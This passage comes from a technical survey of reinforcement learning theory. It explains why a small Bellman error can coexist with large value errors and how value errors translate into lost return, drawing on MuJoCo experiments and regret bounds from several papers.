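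Two value estimates can have the same average absolute Bellman error even when one's value errors are 100 times larger. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.99. The first estimate is 100 too high everywhere, so its Bellman error is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 everywhere. The second is wrong by only 1 everywhere, but the sign of each error is random. If transitions are deterministic, the size of its Bellman error is 0.01 where two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 where they have opposite signs, which averages to 1.

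Training algorithms square the errors, which makes the comparison slightly worse. The mean squared Bellman error is 1 for the estimate that is wrong by 100 and 1.98 for the estimate that is wrong by 1. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, for any environment and any discount factor above zero, there are pairs of estimates in which the one with the lower Bellman error has the higher value error, and that both differences can be arbitrarily large.

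### How much a small Bellman error can hide

Rearranging the identity gives $\Delta(s,a) = \epsilon(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s',a')]$. This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with the Bellman error in place of the reward. The value error is therefore the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the policy's path:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\epsilon_1 + \gamma^2\epsilon_2 + \dots\right].$$

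Small Bellman errors that share a sign add up over the whole path, while errors of alternating sign offset one another. A loss made of squared or absolute errors discards the signs, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. What remains is a range:

$$\frac{\max|\epsilon|}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \max|\Delta| \;\le\; \frac{\max|\epsilon|}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the discount factor is 0.99 and the largest Bellman error is 1, the largest value error is between about 0.5 and 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the range is about 0.5 to 10. The same ranges hold for the average sizes of the two errors if states are weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run. These ranges can't be narrowed in general. The value error reaches the upper limit when the estimate is too high by the same amount in every state. It reaches the lower limit when two states lead to each other and the estimate is too high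 in one and too low in the other by the same amount.

The upper end of the range is a linear transfer bound, like the one for hinge loss, so driving the Bellman error to zero everywhere also drives the value error to zero. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the constant in the bound is 100, so an engineer who wants to guarantee that every value is correct to within 1 must get every Bellman error below 0.01. Comparing two estimates is harder still, because the engineer can conclude from their largest Bellman errors alone that one is more accurate only if its largest error is at least 199 times smaller than the other's.

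### When the data leave something out

These bounds assume that the Bellman error is measured everywhere the policy goes. A finite training set may be incomplete, and Fujimoto and colleagues use a two-state environment to show what happens when it is. State $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, and every reward is zero, so all true values are zero. The data contain the transition from $s_0$ to $s_1$ but nothing about what follows $s_1$.

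For any number $C$, setting $Q(s_0) = C$ and $Q(s_1) = C/\gamma$ gives a Bellman error of $C - \gamma \cdot C/\gamma = 0$ on the one recorded transition, but the value error at $s_0$ is $C$. The data supply one equation for two unknowns, so infinitely many wrong estimates fit them perfectly. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that one missing state-action pair is enough to cause this, as long as the policy can reach it from somewhere in the data. Conversely, with $Q(s_0) = 0$ and $Q(s_1) = -C/\gamma$, the estimate at $s_0$ is exactly right, but its Bellman error is $C$.

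Data from another policy almost always have such gaps. A robot's actions are continuous, such as joint torques, so the log almost never contains the exact action that the policy under evaluation would take next. The target for each transition then depends on a value estimate that is never checked directly against the data.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, put a number on the gap. Their bound limits the error in the policy's estimated return:

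$$|\text{estimated return} - \text{true return}| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\text{mean squared Bellman error on the data}}.$$

The concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair, with later visits discounted, to how often that pair appears in the data. If the policy makes 10% of its discounted visits to pairs that make up 0.1% of the data, $C_\pi$ is at least 100 and the bound grows at least tenfold. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, $C_\pi$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

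The ratio can be too pessimistic when estimates for different states share parameters. Jiang and Xie show that if both the value function and the Bellman errors are linear in some features, the data need only cover the directions in feature space that the policy uses. Neural networks also generalize from one state to another, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for them.

### Low Bellman error and wrong values in simulated robots

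Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether these problems appear in ordinary use. They took five standard robot tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo and trained an expert policy for each with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm. They then estimated the values of that fixed expert policy with three methods:

- Bellman residual minimization, or BRM, adjusts the network to minimize $(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',a'))^2$. Its gradient changes both $Q(s,a)$ and $Q(s',a')$.
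- Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, uses the same formula but takes $Q(s',a')$ from a slowly updated copy of the network, as DQN does. Its gradient changes only $Q(s,a)$.
- Monte Carlo estimation fits the network to returns that the policy actually earned and does not use the Bellman equation.

Each training set had a million transitions. One set came from the expert, and the other five from increasingly noisy versions of it. At noise level 0.3, for instance, the robot took a completely random action 30% of the time and otherwise took the expert's action plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. The simulator and the expert are deterministic, so the TD error equals the Bellman error. The researchers could also find the true value of any state and action almost exactly by resetting the simulator to it and running the expert for 1,000 steps.

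The table gives results for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the expert's average true value.

| Noise in the data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2441.75 | 0.12 |
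| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At the highest noise level, FQE had 1,600 times the Bellman error of BRM and half its value error. BRM's Bellman error fell from 2.02 to 0.09 as the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, while its value error grew from 0.36 to 0.50. The contrast between the methods was sharper for Humanoid, the most complex of the robots. With noise of 0.5, the Bellman error was 0.07 for BRM and 483.69 for FQE, while the value error was 0.63 for BRM and 0.10 for FQE. FQE had the lower value error on every noisy dataset in all five tasks.

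On HalfCheetah with noise of 0.1 and 0.2, several FQE runs diverged, and Fujimoto and colleagues left them out of the averages. They say this doesn't affect their conclusion, which is about the Bellman error and not which method is better. It does matter to someone choosing a method, because it makes FQE look better than it was in those two rows.

Cancellation alone can't explain BRM's result at the highest noise level. A mean squared Bellman error of 0.09 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.3. If the errors had been no larger than that everywhere the expert goes, no value error could have exceeded 30. But the average value error was roughly 700, half the average true value of about 1,400. Large Bellman errors must therefore lie outside the data. Fujimoto and colleagues also had BRM evaluate a weaker policy from earlier in the expert's training. On the noisiest data, BRM converged to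 the same values for both policies, so its output no longer depended much on which policy it was evaluating.

To test cancellation without missing data, the researchers trained on a single 1,000-step run of the expert that contained every relevant transition. For HalfCheetah, the average absolute errors, in points of return, were as follows:

| Method | Bellman error | Value error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
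| BRM | 0.41 | 23.39 | 57 |
| FQE | 0.76 | 8.89 | 12 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 1 |

The method with the lowest Bellman error had the highest value error. BRM and FQE produced long stretches in which successive estimates were wrong by similar amounts in the same direction, and errors of this kind cancel in the Bellman error. The order did not reverse for Ant, a four-legged robot, where Monte Carlo had the lowest errors of both kinds. But in all five tasks, BRM's value error was at least 37 times its Bellman error, while Monte Carlo's was never more than 1.5 times.

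However, Fujimoto and colleagues found that the two errors correlate strongly among estimates from the same algorithm when both are measured on the expert's own data. For BRM, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across the five tasks. For FQE, they were between 0.72 and 0.81 in four tasks but only 0.11 in Humanoid. Estimates from one algorithm tend to be biased in similar ways, so the size of the Bellman error is more informative when comparing them. This also helps explain why BRM gave good estimates when it trained on the expert's data.

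On slightly noisy test data, with noise of 0.1, all five correlations for BRM turned negative, between −0.46 and −0.83, so a lower Bellman error went with less accurate values. Those for FQE ranged from −0.90 to 0.85. The FQE figures leave out the 30% of estimates with the highest Bellman errors, because this kind of correlation is sensitive to outliers. Someone who wants to use the Bellman error to choose among trained agents usually has noisy data like this.

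### Why fitted Q-evaluation works despite its high Bellman error

In the environment with the missing transition, suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and training starts with $Q(s_0) = 10$ and $Q(s_1) = 0$. The correct values are both zero, so only the first estimate is wrong. BRM can shrink the error on the recorded transition by lowering the first estimate or raising the second, and gradient descent does both. If the two estimates have separate weights, it stops at $Q(s_0) = 4.95$ and $Q(s_1) = 5$. The Bellman error is then zero, but both estimates are now wrong. FQE uses the frozen copy to hold the target at 0.99 × 0, so it lowers $Q(s_0)$ to the correct value of zero and leaves $Q(s_1)$ unchanged.

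FQE succeeds here because the estimate at $s_1$ was already good. If it had been 5, FQE would have moved the first estimate to 4.95 and stopped there. More generally, Fujimoto and colleagues state that an exact FQE update reduces the largest value error on the data if that error is greater than $\gamma$ times the largest average error in the estimates that supply the targets. FQE can therefore work with missing data when the network generalizes well to the missing states and actions. Generalization matters in supervised learning mainly after training, on new examples, but FQE depends on it during training, including the early stages when the network has learned few useful features. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this is one reason results depend so heavily on settings such as the learning rate.

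FQE's loss is no better a measure of accuracy than the Bellman error. The two had almost the same correlation with value error, because FQE's loss measures the distance to a target that keeps changing. FQE uses the Bellman equation to construct a series of regression problems, and its estimates can improve from one to the next even if the remaining Bellman error is large.

The series can also diverge. Jiang and Xie cite a classic result by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy from 1996, in which FQE fails with unlimited data, perfect optimization and a family of functions that contains the true values. In the standard example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The network has a single weight $w$ and estimates the values as $w$ and $2w$, so $w = 0$ is exactly right. The targets for both states are $2\gamma w$. If the data contain the two states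 equally often, the least-squares fit is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1 \cdot 2\gamma w + 2 \cdot 2\gamma w}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.2\,\gamma\,w.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, each round multiplies the weight by 1.188. After 50 rounds the weight is about 5,500 times its starting value, even though every round finds the exact minimum of its regression loss. BRM does not diverge here, because its loss is lowest at $w = 0$.

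The targets are $2\gamma w$ in both states, and the network can't represent them because its outputs always have the form $(w, 2w)$. Theorists rule this out by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that for every function the network can represent, it can also represent the right-hand side of the Bellman equation computed from that function. Jiang and Xie point out that a larger network may violate this assumption by more than a smaller one, because it must also represent the targets of the functions it adds. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger family of functions never makes the best available fit worse.

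Convergence also depends on the mix of data. In the example, the policy soon reaches state 2 and stays there. If all the data came from state 2, each round would multiply the weight by $\gamma$ and the estimates would converge to zero. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) weights each transition by the ratio of how often the policy visits that state and action to how often they appear in the data, and proves that exact ratios restore convergence without Bellman completeness. The method still requires data that cover the states and actions the policy visits, and in practice an algorithm has to estimate the ratios.

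### Bias from chance events

The MuJoCo experiments avoid one further problem, because nothing in them is random. When rewards or next states depend on chance, squaring the TD errors adds a variance term:

$$\text{mean squared TD error} = \text{squared Bellman error} + \text{variance of } \left(r + \gamma Q(s',a')\right).$$

In the two-state game this was 136 = 36 + 100. Supervised regression also has a variance term, but it comes from noise in fixed labels, so it adds the same amount to every candidate's loss and doesn't change which candidate is best. In BRM the target contains $Q$, so the algorithm can reduce the variance by changing its estimates.

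In a game that begins with a coin flip, heads leads to a state that pays 20, and tails leads to a state that pays nothing. Without discounting, the true values are 10 before the flip and 20 or 0 after it. With these values, the squared TD error is 100 on the flip and 0 on the payout, for an average of 50. Changing the last two estimates to 15 and 5 makes the squared error 25 on both steps, so the average falls to 25. Minimizing the squared TD error therefore gives the wrong values even with unlimited data and a separate weight for every state. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) describes the squared TD error as a biased proxy for the squared Bellman error.

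Leemon Baird identified this problem in 1995 and proposed a remedy called double sampling. The algorithm draws two independent outcomes from the same state and action, then multiplies their TD errors instead of squaring one. When the agent in the two-state game valued *draw* at 4, its TD errors were −16 and +4 with equal probability. The product of two independent errors is 256 a quarter of the time, −64 half the time and 16 a quarter of the time, which averages 36, the correct squared Bellman error. But drawing twice requires returning to exactly the same situation, which is possible in a simulator but not with a log of patients or customers.

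András Antos and colleagues proposed another correction in 2008. A second function learns to predict the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, and the algorithm subtracts that function's squared error from the loss. In the game, the best prediction of the payout is 10, which has a squared error of 100, so the corrected loss is 136 − 100 = 36. This works only if the second function can represent the average target for every candidate $Q$. Otherwise the algorithm subtracts too much and the Bellman error looks smaller than it is. Jiang and Xie note that if the second function comes from the same family as $Q$, this requirement is Bellman completeness, so BRM and FQE rely on the same assumption. FQE doesn't need the correction, because its frozen copy fixes the targets during each fit.

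### States that look the same

Sutton and Barto raise a more basic objection in their textbook. If an agent can't tell some states apart, it may be impossible to determine the Bellman error from any amount of data. They give an example of two environments that produce identical data but have different Bellman errors.

The first has two states, A and B. From A, the agent moves to B with a reward of 0. From B, it either returns to A with a reward of 1 or stays in B with a reward of −1, with equal probability.

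The second environment replaces B with two states, B and B′, that look the same to the agent. A leads to either with equal probability. B always gives a reward of 1 and returns to A. B′ always gives a reward of −1 and then leads to B or B′ with equal probability. In both environments, the agent sees an A, then a run of apparent Bs that each give a reward of −1 except the last, which gives 1. Each run length has the same probability in both environments.

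An estimate of zero everywhere has no Bellman error in the first environment, because the rewards of 1 and −1 average to zero at B. In the second, it has an error of size 1 at both B and B′. The three states occur equally often, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3. Zero everywhere minimizes the Bellman error in the first environment, but in the second the minimizing estimates approach −1/2 for A and 0 for the apparent B as the discount factor approaches 1. An algorithm using only the data can't determine which of these estimates minimizes the error in its environment.

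The size of the value error also cannot be learned from such data, but the same estimate minimizes it in both environments. An algorithm can find that estimate by fitting observed returns, as Monte Carlo methods do. The estimate that minimizes the Bellman error cannot be learned from such data.

The objection doesn't apply if the network's input fully identifies the state, as a simulator's complete list of positions and velocities does. It can apply to a single frame of a video game, which may not show which way a ball is moving. Researchers have responded by changing the objective. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) defines a version of the Bellman error that depends only on what the data can identify. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) defines a "Bellman risk" in terms of observed features and rewards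 and proves that it can be learned, but neither result makes the original Bellman error measurable.

### Two ways to solve an equation that has no exact solution

If a family of functions doesn't contain the true values, no estimate in it satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere. BRM picks the estimate in the family with the smallest mean squared Bellman error, while FQE, when it converges, reaches the TD fixed point. If you compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from the fixed point and then find the closest function in the family, you get the fixed point back. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, compared the two solutions for linear value functions and found that either can be better.

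He showed that the two objectives are related by Pythagoras's theorem:

$$(\text{Bellman error})^2 = (\text{projected Bellman error})^2 + (\text{distance from the targets to the family})^2.$$

The projected Bellman error is the part of the Bellman error that the family of value functions can represent. At the temporal-difference (TD) fixed point this part is zero, but the rest of the Bellman error can be arbitrarily large.

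The two-state chain on which FQE diverged illustrates this if state 1 now pays a reward of 1. The true values are 1 and 0, but the estimates must still have the form $w$ and $2w$, and each state still makes up half the data. Scherrer's formulas give the following values:

| Solution | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0 |
| Closest possible estimate | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| TD fixed point, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 5 | 10 |
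| Smallest Bellman error, $\gamma = 0.8$ | −1.15 | −2.31 |
| TD fixed point, $\gamma = 0.83$ | 50 | 100 |
| Smallest Bellman error, $\gamma = 0.83$ | −1.20 | −2.39 |

Neither solution is good, but the TD fixed point grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 5/6, where it no longer exists. At $\gamma = 0.8$, its value errors are 4 and 10 even though its projected Bellman error is zero. BRM's solution stays bounded because the Bellman error limits the value error, up to a constant that depends on the discount factor and the data. The TD fixed point has no such guarantee in general, but if the data come from the policy under evaluation, its error is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the smallest possible, a factor of about 7 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

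In other environments the TD fixed point is better. Suppose state X leads to state Y, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The network can give Y any value but can only give X a value of zero. The TD fixed point values Y correctly at 10. BRM minimizes $(Q(Y) - 10)^2 + (0 - 0.9\,Q(Y))^2$ and values Y at 5.5, because lowering Y's value reduces the Bellman error at X, even though the estimate for X cannot improve. Scherrer notes that this can have dramatic consequences for an agent that chooses actions, because its choices depend on the values of future states such as Y.

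To see which case is more common, he generated random chains of up to 30 states with random features and random weights on the states, using discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999. The TD fixed point was closer to the true values in more than half of the problems for every combination of sizes. But its error was occasionally huge, so BRM did better on the average ratio of the two errors. The best bounds he could derive without using the reward rarely predicted which method would do better on a given problem. He computed both solutions exactly from a known model, so the results leave out the difficulties BRM has with sampled data.

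In Scherrer's simulations, the approximators were usually too simple to represent the true values, but no transitions were missing. BRM's guarantee is valuable under those conditions. The robot experiments instead used networks flexible enough to reach a very low Bellman error, and their noisy datasets lacked the expert's own next actions. With those actions missing, a flexible network can satisfy the Bellman equation on the data without learning the right values.

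In *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, Lee and Yang (2026) argue that minimizing the Bellman error deserves more attention because gradient descent on a fixed loss can converge where repeated fitting does not, although they acknowledge that it is often less efficient in practice. Patterson and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive about which of the two objectives is better. Their generalized objective includes both as special cases, and they found that giving more weight to states frequently visited by the evaluated policy significantly improved the solution's accuracy.

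## How does an error in estimated values turn into lost return?

Policy evaluation holds the policy fixed, so an inaccurate estimate doesn't affect what the agent does. An agent that acts greedily on its estimates can lose return, but only when an error changes which action looks best. In the two-state game, the pessimistic agent lost return this way, while the optimistic agent had larger errors and lost none. The oldest theorems on the subject bound the lost return using only the size of the largest error.

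### The worst case for a given value error

Suppose every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimal value $Q^*$. If action $a$ is best in some state and the greedy policy picks $b$, then $Q(s,b) \ge Q(s,a)$. The estimate for $a$ is at least $Q^*(s,a) - \varepsilon$ and the estimate for $b$ is at most $Q^*(s,b) + \varepsilon$, so

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

One such mistake, followed by perfect play, costs at most $2\varepsilon$. But the greedy policy may make another mistake at every later step, and its regret is the discounted sum of these costs along its own path:

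$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le 2\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee (1994) proved this bound as a corollary in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. Their main theorem covers an agent that estimates state values and already knows the rewards and transition probabilities. That agent's lost return is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is slightly smaller because the errors enter only through the value of the next state, which the agent discounts.

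With a discount factor of 0.99, the action-value bound is $200\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound is uninformative once the largest error reaches 0.5. For the bound to guarantee a return within 1 point of the optimum, every estimate must be correct to within 0.005.

No smaller bound holds for all environments. For example, a machine might have two buttons, one giving a reward of 1 per press and the other 0.98, forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true values are 100 and 99.98. If the agent estimates both at 99.99 and always picks the worse button, its return is 98 instead of 100, and this loss of 2 is exactly 200 times its error of 0.01. The loss is this large relative to the error because the agent faces the same close decision at every step and always gets it wrong. In the two-state game, the agent makes only one decision.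 The pessimistic agent's largest value error there was 6, so the bound allows a loss of 2 × 6/0.1 = 120, but the actual loss was 4.

Singh and Yee also caution that an agent can fail completely and still have a small regret. If a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away and the discount factor is 0.9, a perfect agent's return is 0.000027. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore has a regret of only 0.000027.

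### Starting from the Bellman error

Since $\varepsilon$ depends on the unknown $Q^*$, a more practical bound starts from the Bellman error. For an agent that is looking for the best policy, this compares $Q(s,a)$ with the expected value of $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If its size is at most $\delta$ everywhere, the value error is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, as in policy evaluation. Substituting this into the bound above gives $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $20{,}000\,\delta$ with a discount factor of 0.99. Williams and Baird (1994), in *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions*, removed one of the two factors and obtained

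$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

which is $200\,\delta$. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof of a more detailed version. Write $b_t$ for the Bellman error at step $t$, positive when the estimate is too high.

1. The greedy policy's estimated value at the start exceeds its true return by the discounted sum of $b_t$ along its own path.
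2. The optimal policy's true return exceeds its estimated value by at most the discounted sum of $-b_t$ along the optimal path.
3. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate, so its estimated value is at least as high as the optimal policy's.

Together these give

$$\text{regret} \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{optimal}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t(-b_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{greedy}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, b_t\Big].$$

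Each sum is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which gives Williams and Baird's bound. The agent loses return by underestimating the value of the actions the optimal policy would take or overestimating the value of the actions it takes itself.

In the two-state game, the pessimistic agent's only Bellman error is −6 at *draw*. The optimal path reaches *draw* one step later, so the first sum is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The agent's own path stops at once, so the second sum is zero. The inequality therefore limits the loss to 5.4, close to the actual loss of 4. The optimistic agent's only Bellman error is +10 at *draw*, and it follows the optimal path, so the sums are −9 and +9. These add to zero, which is the agent's exact regret. With absolute values instead of signed errors, the limit would have been 18.

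The button machine shows that bounding the loss directly from Bellman error can give a much tighter bound than using value error. If the agent estimates both buttons at 99, its Bellman errors are −0.01 and +0.01. Williams and Baird's bound is then 200 × 0.01 = 2, which is exactly what the agent loses if it breaks the tie by choosing the worse button. The largest value error is 1, so the bound based on value error allows a loss of 200.

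DQN reduces neither $\varepsilon$ nor $\delta$. Its theoretical prototype is fitted Q-iteration, which repeats the regressions of FQE but uses the highest estimate at the next state in its target. If every regression is accurate to within $\eta$ everywhere, the regret is eventually at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$. Munos (2007) proves this standard result in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows a regret of 19,800 times the regression error. Xie and Jiang report that the squared factor is unavoidable for this family of algorithms. They also show that accurate regressions don't guarantee a small Bellman error, contrary to a popular belief.

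### Why averaged errors bring in coverage

All these bounds use the largest error in any state, but regression reduces an average error. Munos points out that converting the average directly into a limit on the largest error gives a very loose bound. If the root-mean-square error over a million states is 0.01, a single state could have an error of $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$. Whether that error matters depends on how often the agent visits that state.

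Munos therefore weighted the errors by where policies go, which brings in a concentrability coefficient like the one for policy evaluation. In the inequality above, the relevant visits are those of the optimal policy and the greedy policy. With one coefficient for each, the bound becomes

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\sqrt{C_{\text{optimal}}} + \sqrt{C_{\text{greedy}}}}{1-\gamma} \times \text{root-mean-square Bellman error on the data}.$$

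If the data match both policies perfectly, both coefficients are 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is then 200, and it rises to 1,000 if both coefficients are 25.

Nobody knows the optimal policy during training, or the final greedy policy before training ends. Xie and Jiang's guarantees therefore require data that cover every policy the algorithm might output. Munos's coefficient is stricter because it also covers agents that switch policies from step to step. The coefficient is small when transitions are very random, because every policy then visits much the same states. When transitions are deterministic, one version can be as large as the number of states.

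Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) showed in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that the lost return depends on the average over the data of the squared visit ratio, rather than on the largest ratio. A state's visit ratio is its share of the policy's visits divided by its share of the data. Suppose 1% of a policy's visits go to states that make up 0.01% of the data, and its other visits are distributed as in the data. The largest ratio is then 100, and using it would multiply the error by $\sqrt{100} = 10$. The squared ratio averages only about 2, so the error is multiplied by about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ instead.

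An algorithm that minimizes squared Bellman error can't benefit from the offsetting sums that gave the optimistic agent a regret of zero. Xie and Jiang's algorithm, MABO, avoids squares. It reweights the data to imitate how often different policies would visit each state and action, averages the signed errors under each weighting, and minimizes the largest absolute average. It needs a family of weighting functions rich enough to represent those visit frequencies.

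### Only the order of the actions matters

Even a perfectly measured value error can say little about the greedy policy. The two estimates below are for a single state with two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Largest error | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10.0 | 9.9 | – | Action 1 |
| First estimate | 110.0 | 109.9 | 100 | Action 1 (right) |
| Second estimate | 9.94 | 9.96 | 0.06 | Action 2 (wrong) |

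Errors can change the greedy choice only if they change the difference between the actions' estimated values. The action gap here is 0.1, so the agent always chooses correctly if both errors are smaller than 0.05.

The gap is also the return an agent loses by choosing the wrong action. An agent easily confuses two actions with nearly equal values, but it loses little by doing so. When the gap is wide, a mistake loses more return, but only a large error in the estimated values can cause one. The classical bound does not account for this relationship and counts a loss of $2\varepsilon$ at every step. Amir-massoud Farahmand first used the action gap to explain why greedy policies can be better than their value estimates. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the idea to derive rates at which regret shrinks as data accumulate.

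They assume a margin condition, which limits how often the agent meets close decisions. Let $g(s)$ be the action gap in state $s$. For every policy the algorithm might output, and every threshold $x$, the condition requires

$$P\big(0 < g(s) \le x\big) \le \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where the probability is over the states the policy visits. States in which all actions are equally good don't count, because no choice there is wrong. A large $\alpha$ means that close decisions are rare.

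If every value error is at most $\varepsilon$, the greedy policy can go wrong only in states whose gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. It loses at most $2\varepsilon$ in each of them, so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{x_0}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the classical bound. With $\alpha = 1$, which holds when gaps spread evenly between 0 and $x_0$, the regret shrinks with the square of the value error. If every nonzero gap exceeds some minimum, the regret is zero once the errors are small enough. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99 and $x_0 = 1$:

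| Largest value error | Classical bound | Gaps spread evenly from 0 to 1 | All gaps at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Ambiguous messages had the same effect on the regret bounds for classification, and Hu and colleagues adapted their argument from that field.

An estimate based on $n$ transitions typically has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under the margin condition, the average regret then falls like $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$. For value functions that are linear in a set of features, Hu and colleagues proved that $\alpha = 1$ if no policy concentrates its visits too heavily in one part of the feature space. The regret then falls like $1/n$, so halving it takes twice as much data instead of the four times as much that older analyses implied. When the states fit in a table, the nonzero gaps have a positive minimum,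 so the average regret falls exponentially with $n$.

They checked the linear result in a simulated problem with two actions, states in a unit square and a discount factor of 0.9. They ran fitted Q-iteration 70 times at each of five dataset sizes, from 64 to 512 transitions. On log-log axes, the plot of regret against dataset size had a slope of −0.96 (75% interval ±0.08). A rate of $1/n$ would give a slope of −1, and the older rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ would give −0.5.

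The theorem requires an estimate that is accurate at each state and action, not just on average. Hu and colleagues obtained such estimates for linear functions by assuming Bellman completeness and good coverage. They expect $\alpha = 1$ in most problems with continuous states, but they left a proof for nonlinear value functions to future work. The rates describe how regret falls as the dataset grows, and don't imply that further reducing the loss on the same data will reduce regret.

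### When actions are continuous

A robot's torque or a shop's price can vary by any amount, so there is always another action with almost the same value as the best one. The action gap is then zero in practically every state. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, replace it with three quantities:

- The growth exponent $p$ describes how sharply value falls away from the best action. An action at distance $d$ from it loses at least $c\,d^{\,p}$, where the sharpness $c$ depends on the state. A smooth peak typically has $p = 2$.
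- The smoothness exponent $q$ describes the estimation error. Between two actions at distance $d$, the error changes by at most $\Lambda d^{\,q}$, where $\Lambda$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- The margin exponent $m$ limits how often the agent visits states with a flat peak. The probability that $c$ is below $t$ is at most proportional to $t^{1/m}$.

If the greedy action is at distance $d$ from the best one, its loss is at least $c\,d^{\,p}$. It is also at most $\Lambda d^{\,q}$, because otherwise the estimate would have favoured the best action. Combining the two limits $d$, and therefore the loss:

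$$d \le \left(\frac{\Lambda}{c}\right)^{1/(p-q)}, \qquad \text{loss} \le \Lambda^{p/(p-q)}\,c^{-q/(p-q)}.$$

With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the loss is at most $\Lambda^2/c$, so it again shrinks with the square of the error.

Suppose the true value of an action $a$ between 0 and 1 is $10 - (a - 0.5)^2$, and the estimate is too high by $0.1a$. The agent picks 0.55 instead of the best action, 0.5, and loses only 0.0025, even though the estimate is wrong by up to 0.1. An uneven error of the same size can cause a much larger loss. If the estimate is 0.1 too high at exactly 0.9 and 0.1 too low everywhere else, the agent picks 0.9 and loses 0.16.

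Averaged over states, Wang and colleagues find that regret falls like

$$n^{-\min\left\{\frac{p}{2(p-q)},\; \frac{m+1}{2m}\right\}},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when the two exponents are equal. With $p = 2$, $q = 1$ and $m = 2$, the rate is $n^{-0.75}$. With $q = 0$, when the error may jump between neighbouring actions, it returns to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no better rate is possible under these assumptions. They verified that $q$ is above zero in models of inventory control and service allocation in which the system's dynamics are known and only the random demand or service times must be learned. A neural network trained on sparse data has no such guarantee of a smooth error.

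*Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) similarly proves that in continuous problems that satisfy certain stability conditions, the greedy policy's lost return is at most proportional to the square of the Bellman error. This holds only for estimates already close to the optimal value function.

### Policy search on return and on the residual

These theorems do not show whether minimizing the Bellman error is a good way to find a policy in practice. Geist and colleagues compared it with maximizing return directly in an experiment that used the same kind of policy in both cases and changed only the objective.

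Their Bellman residual uses the policy's true values, and in state $s$ it equals

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

This is how much the agent would gain by taking the best action now and then following its current policy. It is never negative, so averaging it involves no squares and none of the bias from chance events that affects squared TD errors. Geist and colleagues proved that

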